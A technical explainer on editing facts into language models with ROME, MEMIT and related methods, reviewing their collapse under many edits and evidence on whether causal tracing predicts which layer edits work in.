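MEMIT kept most of its effect at a scale where the alternatives failed. The fine-tuned model scored well on efficacy but generated extremely repetitive text. ROME worked well for up to 10 edits but had begun to deteriorate at 32. After 10,000 edits, it scored about 50% on all three tests, the same as choosing at random between the two objects. MEMIT also had side effects, lowering success on neighbouring subjects in GPT-J by almost ten points. Some relations were harder to edit than others, and the sport an athlete plays was difficult to change with every method.

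### What an edit does not reach

The model produces the key for the Space Needle when it processes the words "Space Needle". A prompt that describes the tower without naming it produces other keys, so the edit may have no effect. ROME can therefore fail on more than reversed statements. For example, after an edit that made English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, a GPT model answered English when the prompt named her, but still answered French when the prompt identified her by one of her films.

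The edit can also change the model's answers for inputs that nobody meant to change. An edit to where cheese comes from changed the answers for some individual kinds of cheese, but not for the French word "fromage". The effect on another word depends on how its key aligns with the read direction, which may not match how closely the words are related in meaning. CounterFact's paraphrases all contain the subject's name, so an edit can get a high paraphrase score despite both kinds of failure. A high score shows that the model retrieves the new answer from the name in many contexts, but not that other facts that depend on the old answer have changed to match.

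### When a single edit breaks the model

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) was the first to report that a single ROME edit can disable a model. After such an edit, the model may repeat one word endlessly, lose its earlier edits and fail at unrelated tasks. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) traced these failures to ROME's published code, which did not implement the formula in the ROME paper.

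The code used two different keys for the same subject. One was the averaged key k*, and the other was the key kᵒ from the prompt without any prefix:

Δ = (v* − Wkᵒ)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹kᵒ).

In the correct formula, the denominator k*ᵀC⁻¹k* is always positive. With two different keys, it can come close to zero, which makes the change to the weights very large. Suppose that in the two-key example k* is b = (1, 0) as before, but the prompt without a prefix gives kᵒ = (1, 0.9). The denominator falls from 1 to 0.1, and the code would add [[0, 0], [11, −11]] instead of [[0, 0], [2, −2]]. The edited matrix still returns exactly (1, 2) for kᵒ, so the edit would pass an efficacy test on the bare prompt. But the output for (0, 1) moves by 11 units instead of 2.

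Gupta and colleagues repaired the code in two ways. r-ROME uses the averaged key throughout, as originally intended, and p-ROME uses the key without prefixes throughout. They tested the original code and both repairs on 5,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, first making each edit on a fresh copy of the model and then making the edits one after another on the same copy. Each table cell gives the success rates for efficacy, paraphrases and neighbours, in that order.

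| Version | Separate edits | Successive edits |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 99.9 / 96.3 / 75.8 | 62.4 / 59.1 / 52.1 |
| r-ROME | 99.7 / 99.1 / 80.6 | 97.9 / 96.2 / 59.5 |
| p-ROME | 99.9 / 97.0 / 80.0 | 99.9 / 94.1 / 52.6 |

The repair makes only a modest difference for separate edits, so the original comparison with fine-tuning still stands, but it makes a large difference for successive edits. ROME's failure in the MEMIT experiments therefore probably came at least partly from the code and not from the idea of rank-one edits. Even with r-ROME, success on neighbouring subjects fell to about 60%, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the model still degrades as edits accumulate.

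*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) describes an equivalent repair, C-ROME. Editing with the averaged key prevented collapse on the facts that had previously caused it, but the model often failed to give the new answer. The test prompts had no prefix, and for these facts their keys differed greatly from the averaged key. Adding a random prefix to the test prompts as well raised efficacy to 100% in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and to 91% in Llama 2 7B. Paraphrases of the same facts succeeded in only 17% to 33% of cases, compared with 42% to 50% for other facts. For some subjects, then, the key depends so strongly on whether other text comes before the name that a rank-one edit made for one context fails in the other.

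### Damage to related facts

Even an edit with consistent keys can harm facts connected to the edited one. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*. They trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on text about an artificial world of 2,048 entities, arranged in three separate circular orders. The text described which entities lay one to four steps from each other in either direction. The model learned these relations with 94% to 99% accuracy. When the researchers projected its internal representations into a few dimensions, the entities formed rings that matched the circular orders.

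They then used ROME to give an entity a false neighbour. When the false neighbour was one step away from the true one, accuracy in another of the circular orders fell by an average of 1.9 percentage points. At two steps it fell by 66.7 points, and at four by 75.4. Correcting a fact that the model had learned wrongly also lowered accuracy, by an average of about 22 points.

Nishi and colleagues call the underlying effect representation shattering. They measured the distances between all pairs of entities in the model's representations before and after an edit, then calculated the overall change relative to the original distances. This measure rose from 1.8 for the shortest edits to about 28 for the longest. In the experiment with corrective edits, it accounted for 90.5% of the variance in lost accuracy. They consider this strong evidence, though not formal proof, that distorted representations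 cause the losses.

The damage is much smaller in large models, where a single ROME edit leaves most neighbouring answers intact. The two-layer model has very few weights to absorb a change, and it learned only these rings. But the direction of the effect may carry over. Nishi and colleagues used MEMIT to make 36 false edits to the order of the months in Llama 3 8B, such as changing the month eight months after January from September to August. As the false answers moved further from the true ones, the ring of months in the model's representations became more distorted, and its score on a general reasoning benchmark gradually declined. CounterFact would miss much of this because it doesn't control how far the new object is from the old one or test the relations among the objects.

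### Long sequences of edits

Facts change over time, so an editor would need to edit the same model repeatedly. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* tested MEMIT on up to 2,000 successive edits of GPT-J. At first, the model's recall of neighbouring facts worsened steadily. Then the weights in the edited layers suddenly moved much further from their original values, and the model lost its abilities. MEMIT's gradual phase lasted much longer than ROME's, although the ROME runs predate the repaired code.

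Whether edits are made in one batch or over many rounds matters as much as the number of edits. When MEMIT was used to write 10,000 facts into GPT-J in one batch, 98.9% succeeded. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used MEMIT to write 10,000 CounterFact facts into the same model in 100 rounds of 100, and efficacy was 54.0%, again close to chance. The two experiments may have used different settings, but the formula suggests a reason for the gap. A single batch balances all the new keys against each other. In later rounds, C₀ still describes the keys that the original model produced from ordinary text, so it does not specifically protect the facts written in earlier rounds. Those rounds have also changed the layers that produce the keys.

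AlphaEdit (Fang et al., 2024) tries to prevent this interference by restricting every update to the null space of a sample of existing keys. The update's read directions must be at right angles to those keys, so the outputs for those keys do not change. In the two-key example, (1, −1) spans the null space of a. When the keys extend in every direction, no direction is at right angles to all of them, so the method uses directions in which they extend very little.

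Zhang and colleagues found that AlphaEdit delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. They edited the 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3 and tracked its performance on GLUE, a set of language tasks such as recognizing paraphrases. Performance was near zero after 3,000 edits with MEMIT and collapsed completely after 8,000 with AlphaEdit.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause in the singular value decomposition of the edited matrices. This decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of outer products, each with a read direction, a write direction and a strength called its singular value. The read directions are all at right angles to each other, and so are the write directions. When the researchers kept only the strongest outer products, up to 5% of the sum of all singular values, the model still reached about 63% of its original GLUE performance. When they added random changes of equal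 size to different groups of directions, changes to the strongest directions did the most harm. They then applied 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 rounds. Performance was stable for about ten rounds but had collapsed by the twentieth, and by then some of the strongest directions were almost at right angles to their original directions.

Their remedy, REVIVE, filters the updates that another method produces. It expresses each update in terms of the original matrix's singular directions and deletes every part that reads from or writes to the strongest ones. After 10,000 edits, it improved both MEMIT and AlphaEdit considerably (LLaMA 3, CounterFact, success rates in per cent):

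| Method | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 9.4 | 89.7 |
| MEMIT | 55.0 | 48.1 |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 84.6 | 62.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 56.9 | 52.3 |
| AlphaEdit with REVIVE | 90.1 | 60.2 |

Across the methods they tested, models with REVIVE also kept an average of 86% of their GLUE performance. This improvement makes the spectral explanation more plausible, but REVIVE also limits how much the matrix grows. In GPT-J, 10,000 MEMIT edits increased one measure of a matrix's overall size from 106 to 20,947 without REVIVE, but only to 163 with it. A matrix that has grown two-hundredfold would probably stop working whichever directions had grown, so the experiment doesn't show whether REVIVE helps by protecting particular directions or by limiting overall size. Much of the original difficulty also remains, since success on neighbouring subjects fell from 89.7% to about 60% even with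 REVIVE.

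## Does causal tracing predict where an edit will succeed?

Meng and colleagues found that causal traces and ROME edits were strongest in roughly the same layers, but only on average. Individual facts may behave differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that we trace three facts and edit each of them in two layers:

| | Tracing effect, layer 6 | Tracing effect, layer 20 | Edit success, layer 6 | Edit success, layer 20 |
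|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Fact B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Fact C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

On average, tracing effects are larger and edits are more successful in layer 6 than in layer 20. Fact C has a larger tracing effect in layer 20 but is still easier to edit in layer 6. Within either layer, facts with larger tracing effects are slightly harder to edit. A correlation across layers uses only the averages in the bottom row, so it can have the opposite sign from a correlation across facts within a layer. If the correlation across facts is close to zero, tracing a particular fact gives an editor no information beyond those averages.

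### 652 facts at nine layers

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* made the comparison across 652 facts in GPT-J. The researchers selected these from about 10% of CounterFact, keeping facts where the true object appeared in the first 36 tokens of the model's continuation. They traced each fact, then used ROME to write in the false object separately at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28, which gives almost 5,900 fact-layer pairs. Layer 6 is ROME's default for GPT-J and was chosen from the average traces.

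They measured the success of each edit with a rewrite score, which is the increase in the false object's probability as a fraction of the largest possible increase:

rewrite score = [P_after(false object) − P_before(false object)] / [1 − P_before(false object)].

An edit that raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.95 gains 0.93 out of a possible 0.98, so it scores about 0.95. For the traces, the researchers divided the usual tracing effect by the amount of probability that the noise had removed. This fractional tracing effect is 0 if restoring the state changes nothing and 1 if it brings back the original probability. They restored MLP outputs in windows of five layers, so the value for layer 6 describes layers 4 to 8. At each layer, they used the token with the largest effect.

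At layer 6, the correlation between ROME's edit success and the strength of the tracing effect was −0.13, so ROME tended to do slightly worse on facts with stronger tracing effects there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. If tracing found where the model stores a fact, and edits worked best there, the correlation should be positive.

The researchers also fitted regressions to the whole set of edits and compared their R², the share of the variance in the rewrite scores that each regression explains. Using the layer alone, which amounts to predicting the layer's average score, gave an R² of 0.947. Using the tracing effect alone gave 0.016. Using both, with a separate slope for the tracing effect in each layer, gave 0.948, so adding the tracing effect to the layer explained only another 0.1% of the variance.

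One possible reason is that facts are spread over so many layers that every edit affects part of the fact. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on the 74 facts with concentrated traces. Predicting edit success from the layer alone gave an R² of 0.927, and adding the tracing effect raised it to 0.929, so tracing was no more useful for these facts than for the full set.

### When almost every edit succeeds

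One objection to these numbers is that nearly all edits succeed, which leaves little variation in success for traces to predict. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last. We would therefore expect a weak relationship even if tracing located every fact correctly.

The high R² for the layer also means less than it seems to. The reported errors imply a total variance of about 0.10 in the rewrite scores. If eight layers scored 0.98 and layer 28 scored zero, this alone would produce a variance of 0.095. So layer 28 probably scored close to zero, and most of the 94.7% reflects ROME's failure in that last layer. ROME would be expected to fail there because no attention layer remains after layer 28 to carry the change from the last subject token to the end of the prompt.

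Better evidence comes from measures of success that have more room to vary. The paraphrase score applies the same formula to rephrased prompts. The neighbourhood score is 1 if the edit leaves the false object's probability unchanged for neighbouring subjects, and 0 if it changes that probability as much as possible. The overall score is the mean of all three. For ROME edits that write in a false object, the percentages of variance explained were:

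| Measure of success | Layer alone | Tracing effect alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | 94.7 | 1.6 | 94.8 |
| Paraphrase | 27.9 | 0.1 | 30.3 |
| Neighbourhood | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Overall | 62.0 | 0.3 | 62.9 |

For paraphrases, the choice of layer leaves 72% of the variance unexplained, and the tracing effect explains only 2.4 percentage points of that. The ceiling on rewrite scores can't account for how little tracing explains here. Even the 2.4 points may not support tracing, because R² would rise just as much if edits did worse where tracing effects were stronger. For the overall score, the correlation with tracing was somewhat negative in most layers.

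The researchers also varied the rest of the experiment:

- In GPT-2 XL, with edits at 14 layers, the pattern was very similar.
- On ZSRE, a dataset of natural questions, the layer explained 79.5% of the variance in rewrite scores and the tracing effect alone explained 4.2%.
- Tracing windows of ten layers gave nearly the same results as windows of five.
- Using the tracing effect at the last subject token, where ROME makes its edits, produced no positive correlation at any layer.
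- Replacing causal tracing with another test, which sets MLP outputs at the subject tokens to zero and measures the loss in probability, also gave correlations near zero.

The test may understate how well tracing predicts edit success. The paraphrased prompts begin with unrelated text, which probably adds variation that no trace could predict, and the researchers don't estimate how much of the variance would recur if they repeated the test. Tracing effects also vary with the noise, the window and the phrasing of the prompt, and random error in a predictor weakens its correlation with anything else. Finally, the regressions don't control for which fact is being edited. If some facts have strong traces everywhere and are also hard to edit everywhere, that could hide a positive relationship between tracing and editing within each fact.

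These doubts mainly concern whether storage and editing are unrelated. They give much less reason to use tracing to choose where to edit, since someone editing a model has only the unstable measurement to go by. The researchers caution that they tested short English prompts in two models of at most 6 billion parameters.

### Edits that resemble causal tracing

Writing in a new object is quite different from what causal tracing does, which is to recover the old object from a damaged input. The researchers therefore devised four other editing problems that resemble tracing more closely. Take the fact that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain:

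| Problem | What the edit should do |
|---|---|
| Error Injection | Make the model answer "Sweden" |
| Tracing Reversal | Make it give the answer it gave when noise corrupted the university's name |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact Forcing | Make it answer "Spain" when noise corrupts the university's name |

Error Injection is the usual editing problem. Fact Forcing is the closest to causal tracing, since both start from a noised subject and are meant to raise the probability of the true object. The Fact Erasure experiments used only the 489 facts whose true object had a probability of at least 0.02, so that there was enough probability to reduce.

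They tried each problem with four methods: constrained fine-tuning of one layer, constrained fine-tuning of five adjacent layers, ROME, and MEMIT spread over five layers. Editing five layers covers exactly the layers that the trace restored. In each cell below, the left number is the percentage of variance in rewrite scores that the layer explains, and the right number is the additional percentage that the tracing effect explains.

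| Problem | Fine-tuning, one layer | Fine-tuning, five layers | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | 75.6 + 0.2 | 77.5 + 0.2 | 94.7 + 0.1 | 67.7 + 0.1 |
| Tracing Reversal | 6.7 + 0.0 | 75.1 + 0.1 | 29.4 + 1.5 | 21.2 + 0.6 |
| Fact Erasure | 64.3 + 0.3 | 69.8 + 0.2 | 85.7 + 0.0 | 92.5 + 0.0 |
| Fact Amplification | 38.3 + 1.0 | 42.4 + 1.1 | 88.0 + 0.0 | 90.5 + 0.1 |
| Fact Forcing | 69.7 + 2.7 | 63.4 + 3.2 | 42.2 + 0.3 | 34.5 + 0.9 |

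The largest gain from tracing is 3.2 percentage points. Many of these combinations leave plenty of variance for the traces to explain, which helps to answer the ceiling objection. Matching the five edited layers to the five restored layers made little difference.

The result for Fact Erasure is perhaps the most surprising, because the location of a fact ought to matter most when we try to remove it. But an edit only has to make "Spain" less likely to score well, and it can do this by making some other answer more likely, so a good score doesn't show that the edit removed anything.

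Fact Forcing is a partial exception. With fine-tuning, the tracing effect on its own explained about 10% of the variance, and the relationship was visibly positive at many layers. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* attributes this to the noised input, because changing the target or direction of the edit made little difference in the other problems. The noised input can't be the whole explanation, since ROME and MEMIT used it too, and tracing added less than one percentage point of explained variance for either method. The exception also has little practical use, because these edits work only on noised names. Even for Fact Forcing, the paper reports that always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the traces to choose a layer.

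### The last subject token

Causal tracing led Meng and colleagues to edit at the last subject token, and on average ROME works better there than at other tokens. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* accepts this, but notes that a regression on individual facts would be stronger evidence that tracing predicts the best token.

In GPT-style models, the last subject token has an advantage regardless of where facts are stored, because "le" is the first position at which the model has seen all of "Space Needle". Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tested masked diffusion models, which start with blanks in place of the answer and fill them in over several steps. Every position in these models can use the text on both sides of it, so even the first token of a name can use the rest of the name.

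Park and Jo adapted MEMIT to these models and varied the token at which they applied the edit. In their two main models, LLaDA and Dream, edits again worked best at the last subject token. The same was true of three further models (efficacy as a fraction):

| Model | First subject token | Last subject token | First token after the subject | Final position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-1.5 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
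| DiffuLLaMA | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| DiffuGPT-m | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

In DiffuGPT-m, the smallest of these models, causal traces were strongest at the first subject token, but edits there succeeded much less often than edits at the last. Tracing therefore identified the right part of the prompt, the subject, but not the right token within it, and the recommendation to edit the last subject token still held.

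### Agreement between averages

Park and Jo also compared tracing with editing across layers. They moved a window of four edited layers through each model, one layer at a time, and measured how often a batch of edits succeeded at each position. They then ranked the windows once by edit success and once by average tracing effect, and calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream.

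The correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA is compatible with the near-zero correlations in GPT-J because it measures something different. Park and Jo traced one set of facts and edited another, so they could compare only averages. As the example with three facts shows, averages can agree across layers even when tracing an individual fact doesn't help predict where to edit it. The LLaDA correlation is also weaker evidence than it would be if the windows were separate. Neighbouring windows share three of their four layers, so their scores are far from independent, and two curves that both rise and then fall smoothly easily produce a high rank correlation.

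In Dream, the tracing effect declined after the early-to-middle layers, but edits continued to work well over a much broader range. To check whether a flaw in causal tracing explained this mismatch, Park and Jo tried two other ways to find the important layers. One used gradients to estimate how much each MLP output contributed to the answer, and the other set the MLP outputs in a ten-layer window to zero. In Dream, both had a rank correlation of 0.98 with causal tracing, so the three methods agreed about which layers matter for recall.

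Park and Jo therefore chose their editing layers by trial, selecting the window with the best combined ranking for efficacy and paraphrases. They selected layers 4 to 7 in both LLaDA and Dream, layers 1 to 4 in Llama 3 8B, and layers 7 to 10 in Qwen2.5 7B. Dream's training started from Qwen2.5's weights, so even closely related models can have different best windows.

### Choosing one layer for every fact

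Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, measured how much an editor could gain from knowing the best layer for each fact. Using r-ROME, they tried every layer for every fact and recorded the fact's best result. They compared the average of these results with the average for the single layer that worked best over the whole benchmark, which they call a golden layer. The table shows rewrite accuracy in per cent, with the best layer for each fact on the left of each cell and the golden layer on the right.

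| Model | CounterFact | ZSRE | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 100.0 / 98.7 | 100.0 / 99.9 | 89.0 / 82.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0 / 99.95 | 96.9 / 96.7 | 100.0 / 99.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 97.6 | 93.0 / 85.4 |

On CounterFact, even a perfect method for choosing a layer for each fact could improve rewrite accuracy by no more than 1.3 points. This small margin makes CounterFact a weak test of tracing, as the ceiling objection holds, but it also means that editors would gain little there from tracing individual facts. The possible gain is larger on WikiBio, a benchmark with long prompts, where it reaches six to eight points in two of the models. Even these figures may be too high, since the best of many attempts benefits partly from luck.

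Tracing did not find the best single layer on WikiBio either, although it had seemed to do better across layers. The layer it selected gave a rewrite accuracy of 68.9% in GPT-2 XL and 68.2% in Gemma 3, compared with 82.6% and 85.4% for the best single layer in each model.

Trying every layer is slow, so Datta and colleagues propose a shortcut based on gradients. A gradient gives, for each weight, how much a small change in it would raise or lower the loss. For each query, they compute one gradient for the old answer and another for the new answer, and keep only the entries that belong to a given layer. They then take the dot product of the two:

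score of a layer = sum over queries of (gradient for the old answer) · (gradient for the new answer).

The score is large if the same weights in that layer strongly affect both answers in the same direction. The researchers sum the scores over a small sample of queries, choose the layer with the highest total, and use it for all later edits. In GPT-2 XL, this was at least 30 times faster than trying every layer, whereas causal tracing was sometimes no faster than the full search.

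Datta and colleagues compared choosing layers by gradients with choosing them by causal tracing, using three rank-one or closely related editors in GPT-2 XL. Layers chosen by gradients raised the overall score by an average of 1.94% relative to layers chosen by tracing. Tracing did better in one case, with the EMMET editor on WikiBio. The average advantage of gradients is small, and they also report that tracing does better than choosing layers at random. Traces therefore seem to contain some information about which layers are good to edit on average, but not enough to make them the best guide.

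How much the choice of layer matters depends on the model. On ZSRE, edits to three randomly chosen layers of Llama 2 had an average rewrite accuracy of 95.8%, compared with 96.3% for the layer chosen by gradients. In GPT-2 XL, the figures were 85.4% and 98.5%. If editing almost any layer of a model works, results on that model can't provide much support for a method of choosing layers.

Datta and colleagues also cite Peter Hase's later doctoral thesis, which confirms the weak relationship between tracing and edit success in further models. Hase also led *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, so the thesis isn't an independent replication. In their own experiments, Datta and colleagues test how well editing works at different layers, but they do not repeat the regressions on individual facts.

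### Choosing layers for each input

Some editors still try to choose layers separately for each edit. Gu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, did so in models that answer questions about images. Their editor is a trained network that converts gradients into weight changes, so it differs considerably from ROME. They compared three ways of choosing the layers to edit:

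| Layers | Edited question | Rephrased question | Related questions about the image | Unrelated questions about the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last three | 94.8 | 93.1 | 70.9 | 19.8 |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 95.2 | 93.3 | 75.0 | 17.4 |
| Chosen for each input | 96.0 | 91.1 | 76.3 | 19.7 |

The numbers are success rates in per cent, where success on unrelated questions means that the model's answer stays the same. Compared with editing the last three layers, using tracing to choose the layers raised success on related questions by about four points but changed more answers to unrelated ones. Choosing layers separately for each input raised success on related questions by a further 1.3 points but lowered it on rephrased questions by two. These differences are modest and come from a single model, and it is unclear which one. The paper attributes the comparison to Gemma 3, but the results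 for the last three layers are identical to those it gives elsewhere for InternVL3.5.

The gain on related questions does not show that locating each fact helps, because the method for choosing layers does not search for the old fact. At the last token of the prompt, it converts the hidden state before and after each MLP layer in the upper half of the network into next-token probabilities, and selects the layers that most increase the probability of the new answer. These layers already push the model towards the new answer, but they need not be where it stored the old one. Gu and colleagues could not use causal tracing to choose layers because it took more than nine minutes per edit.

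Newer work on text models also still uses causal tracing. *Moir* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes it in the experimental set-up for MEMIT and AlphaEdit, but the improvement the paper reports is unrelated to the choice of layer. The paper changes only the text used to estimate C, the matrix these editors use to determine which existing keys to protect. It replaces Wikipedia articles with text the model generated from a single random token. After 20,000 AlphaEdit edits, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 solved 79.9% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 10.9% when C came from Wikipedia.

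## Why can an edit work in a layer that does not hold the fact?

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* found that ROME achieved a near-perfect rewrite score in every GPT-J layer it tested except the last, regardless of the causal tracing results. This is partly because a rank-one change can make any matrix return any output for a single key, whether or not the matrix had anything to do with the old fact.

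### A suitable rank-one change always exists

Take any down-projection W, any key k other than zero, and any target value v. Choose a read direction b with b·k = 1, for example k divided by k·k, and let

W′ = W + (v − Wk)bᵀ.

Then W′k = Wk + (v − Wk)(b·k) = v. The old output Wk cancels, so it makes no difference what W contained. A matrix of zeros stores nothing at all, but if k = (1, 2) and v = (5, 10), the formula turns it into

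```
[1  2]
[2  4]
```

which returns (5, 10) for k. Success on the edited prompt is therefore no evidence that the matrix stored the original fact.

Paraphrases and neighbouring subjects are harder tests because they produce other keys. For another key x, the edited matrix returns

W′x = Wx + (v − Wk)(b·x).

A paraphrase gets the new answer if its key x makes b·x close to 1, and a neighbouring subject keeps its old answer if its key makes b·x close to 0. ROME's read direction b, scaled so that b·k = 1, is C⁻¹k / (kᵀC⁻¹k), which depends only on the keys. The layers below and the layer's own up-projection produce those keys without using W. Good generalization and specificity scores therefore mainly show that the layer receives similar keys for one subject in different sentences and dissimilar keys for different subjects. A layer that stores facts about subjects would need such keys, but a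 layer can also receive them without storing anything about the subject, so these scores are only weak evidence of storage.

### Outweighing the old answer

The edit also needs a value that leads the rest of the model to answer "Paris", even though other layers may still contribute "Seattle". Suppose, with invented numbers, that layers 5 to 8 together add 6 units in favour of "Seattle" to the residual stream at the last subject token, and that an edit at layer 15 can add 10 units in favour of "Paris". The attention layers above receive the sum, so the model answers "Paris" although the 6 units for "Seattle" are still there. ROME searches for a value that makes the whole model answer "Paris", so the value it finds already outweighs the other layers' contributions, and ROME does not need to measure them separately.

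An edit in a layer earlier than those that supply the old answer can work the same way if the added vector is large enough to outweigh their output. It might also work by changing the input to those later layers so much that they no longer retrieve "Seattle". Either mechanism could produce a high rewrite score.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* proposes this kind of overriding to explain its results, and summarizes the hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." But the paper also notes that swapping a transformer's layers usually damages the model badly, because each layer depends on getting the right kind of input from the layers before it. The point where information enters the residual stream should therefore matter, so it would be surprising if a fact could enter at almost any layer.

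The difficulty may be smaller than it looks, because swapping layers gives each one inputs that its weights were not trained for, while ROME leaves the layers in order. The hypothesis only requires that some suitable vector exists at each layer. ROME searches for a new value at each layer it edits, so the value for layer 5 can be quite different from the value for layer 21. But this doesn't explain why the search succeeds so widely, and the paper leaves testing the hypothesis to later work.

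### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a more detailed account of how an intervention can succeed in a layer that normally contributes nothing. They study subspace patching, a form of activation patching that copies only part of an activation. In the simplest case, the part is the component along a single direction d of length one. If u_A and u_B are the hidden vectors for prompts A and B, patching from B into A gives

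u_A + [(u_B − u_A)·d] d.

Researchers look for the direction that represents a particular feature by patching along candidate directions. If patching along a direction d makes the model behave as though the feature had changed, d seems to represent that feature.

Makelov and colleagues show with a tiny network why this inference can fail. The network receives a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. The output is therefore always x. Only the third hidden unit carries the number to the output. The first unit is disconnected, because its output weight is zero. The second is dormant: it could affect the output, but its value is zero for every input. Now run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 3:

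| Direction patched | Hidden values after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| First unit | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units equally | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |

Patching the first or the second unit alone has no effect. Patching along the direction halfway between them changes the output to 3, as patching the third unit does. The first unit's value differs between the two runs, and the patch converts this difference into activity in the second unit, which the network had never used.

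In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer's down-projection maps 3,072 hidden dimensions to 768, so its null space has at least 2,304 dimensions. Activations can differ between prompts along these dimensions without affecting the output, as with the first unit in the example.

Makelov and colleagues tested whether such patches arise in practice by returning to the task of completing "John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work had found that the MLP at layer 8 of GPT-2 small contributes almost nothing to this task. The team used gradient descent to find the direction in this MLP's hidden vector whose patching most shifted the model towards the wrong name. They did the same for the residual stream after layer 8, which does carry the relevant information. The table shows the average percentage reduction in the logit difference between the two names. A reduction above 100% means that the model on average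 prefers the wrong name.

| What they patched | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Best direction found | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| The whole vector | −8 | 123.6 |

In the residual stream, removing the disconnected part, which the three name-copying attention heads ignore, made little difference. In the MLP, removing the null-space part eliminated most of the effect, and patching the whole hidden vector slightly helped the model give the right name. The MLP patch changed the final answer in only 4.2% of cases, but a shift of nearly half the logit difference is large for a layer with no apparent role.

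The strongest evidence comes from a test that used an MLP with random weights. The researchers searched for a direction in its hidden vector and added the resulting change in its output to the real MLP's output. This reduced the logit difference more than the direction they found in the trained layer. Random weights hold no learned information about names, so the effect must come from the layer's position between the components that send and receive the information.

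Calling these directions illusory depends on which parts of a network count as real units. In the three-unit network, rotating the axes of the hidden layer gives the supposedly illusory direction the role of the third unit. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that a similar rotation in a transformer would have to mix MLP activations with the residual stream, which seem to serve different functions. They also can't rule out that the layer 8 MLP contains two meaningful signals that cancel. They consider this unlikely, partly because the same argument would apply to nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components.

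### From patches to rank-one edits

Makelov and colleagues also found illusory directions for facts in GPT-2 XL. They took 40 pairs of facts that share a relation, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and patched along a single MLP direction from the last token of one subject into the last token of the other. This often made the model give the first subject's answer for the second. The effect disappeared when they removed the direction's null-space part or patched the whole hidden vector.

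Every patch of this kind has a matching rank-one edit. Multiplying the patched vector by W shows that the patch changes the MLP's output by

[(u_B − u_A)·d] Wd.

A rank-one edit abᵀ changes the output for u_A by (b·u_A)a. This equals the patch's change if a = [(u_B − u_A)·d] Wd and b·u_A = 1. Many read directions b satisfy the second condition, and the one that disturbs the layer's other outputs least is again ROME's, with u_A as the key. The edit matches the patch exactly only at the patched token, because the edit stays in the weights and acts on every token. In practice, though, the patches and the corresponding edits changed the model's answers about equally often.

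A patch can only approximately match a ROME edit. A patch along a direction of length one is often too weak to reproduce what ROME does, so the researchers used a related intervention that replaces the hidden vector x with x − (d·x)d, where d may have any length. They fitted d to each ROME edit. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, the two interventions had similar rewrite scores and disturbed the model by similar amounts, and d was nearly parallel to ROME's read direction. When the researchers removed the null-space part of d, every rewrite score fell below 0.001.

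This suggests that, in those layers, ROME recognizes the subject largely through parts of the hidden vector that the original matrix discarded. The edit makes the matrix respond to this information, which would explain how an edit can work in a layer that played no part in recalling the fact. Creating a new pathway does not necessarily make the edit a bad one. Makelov and colleagues object only to the inference that the fact must have been stored in the edited layer.

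This evidence is limited because the close match does not include layer 18, the layer ROME usually edits in this model. The comparison, which uses rewrite scores and the total disturbance to the layer's output, also does not test whether related facts change as they should.

### The best edit at a random location

If suitable pathways are common, edits at randomly chosen places should often work. Wang and Veitch tested this for a different behaviour, truthfulness, using the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of misconceptions. They began with an existing method, inference-time intervention, which adds a fixed vector to the outputs of selected attention heads. The method trains a probe on each of the model's 1,024 heads and selects the 16 whose activations best distinguish true answers from false ones.

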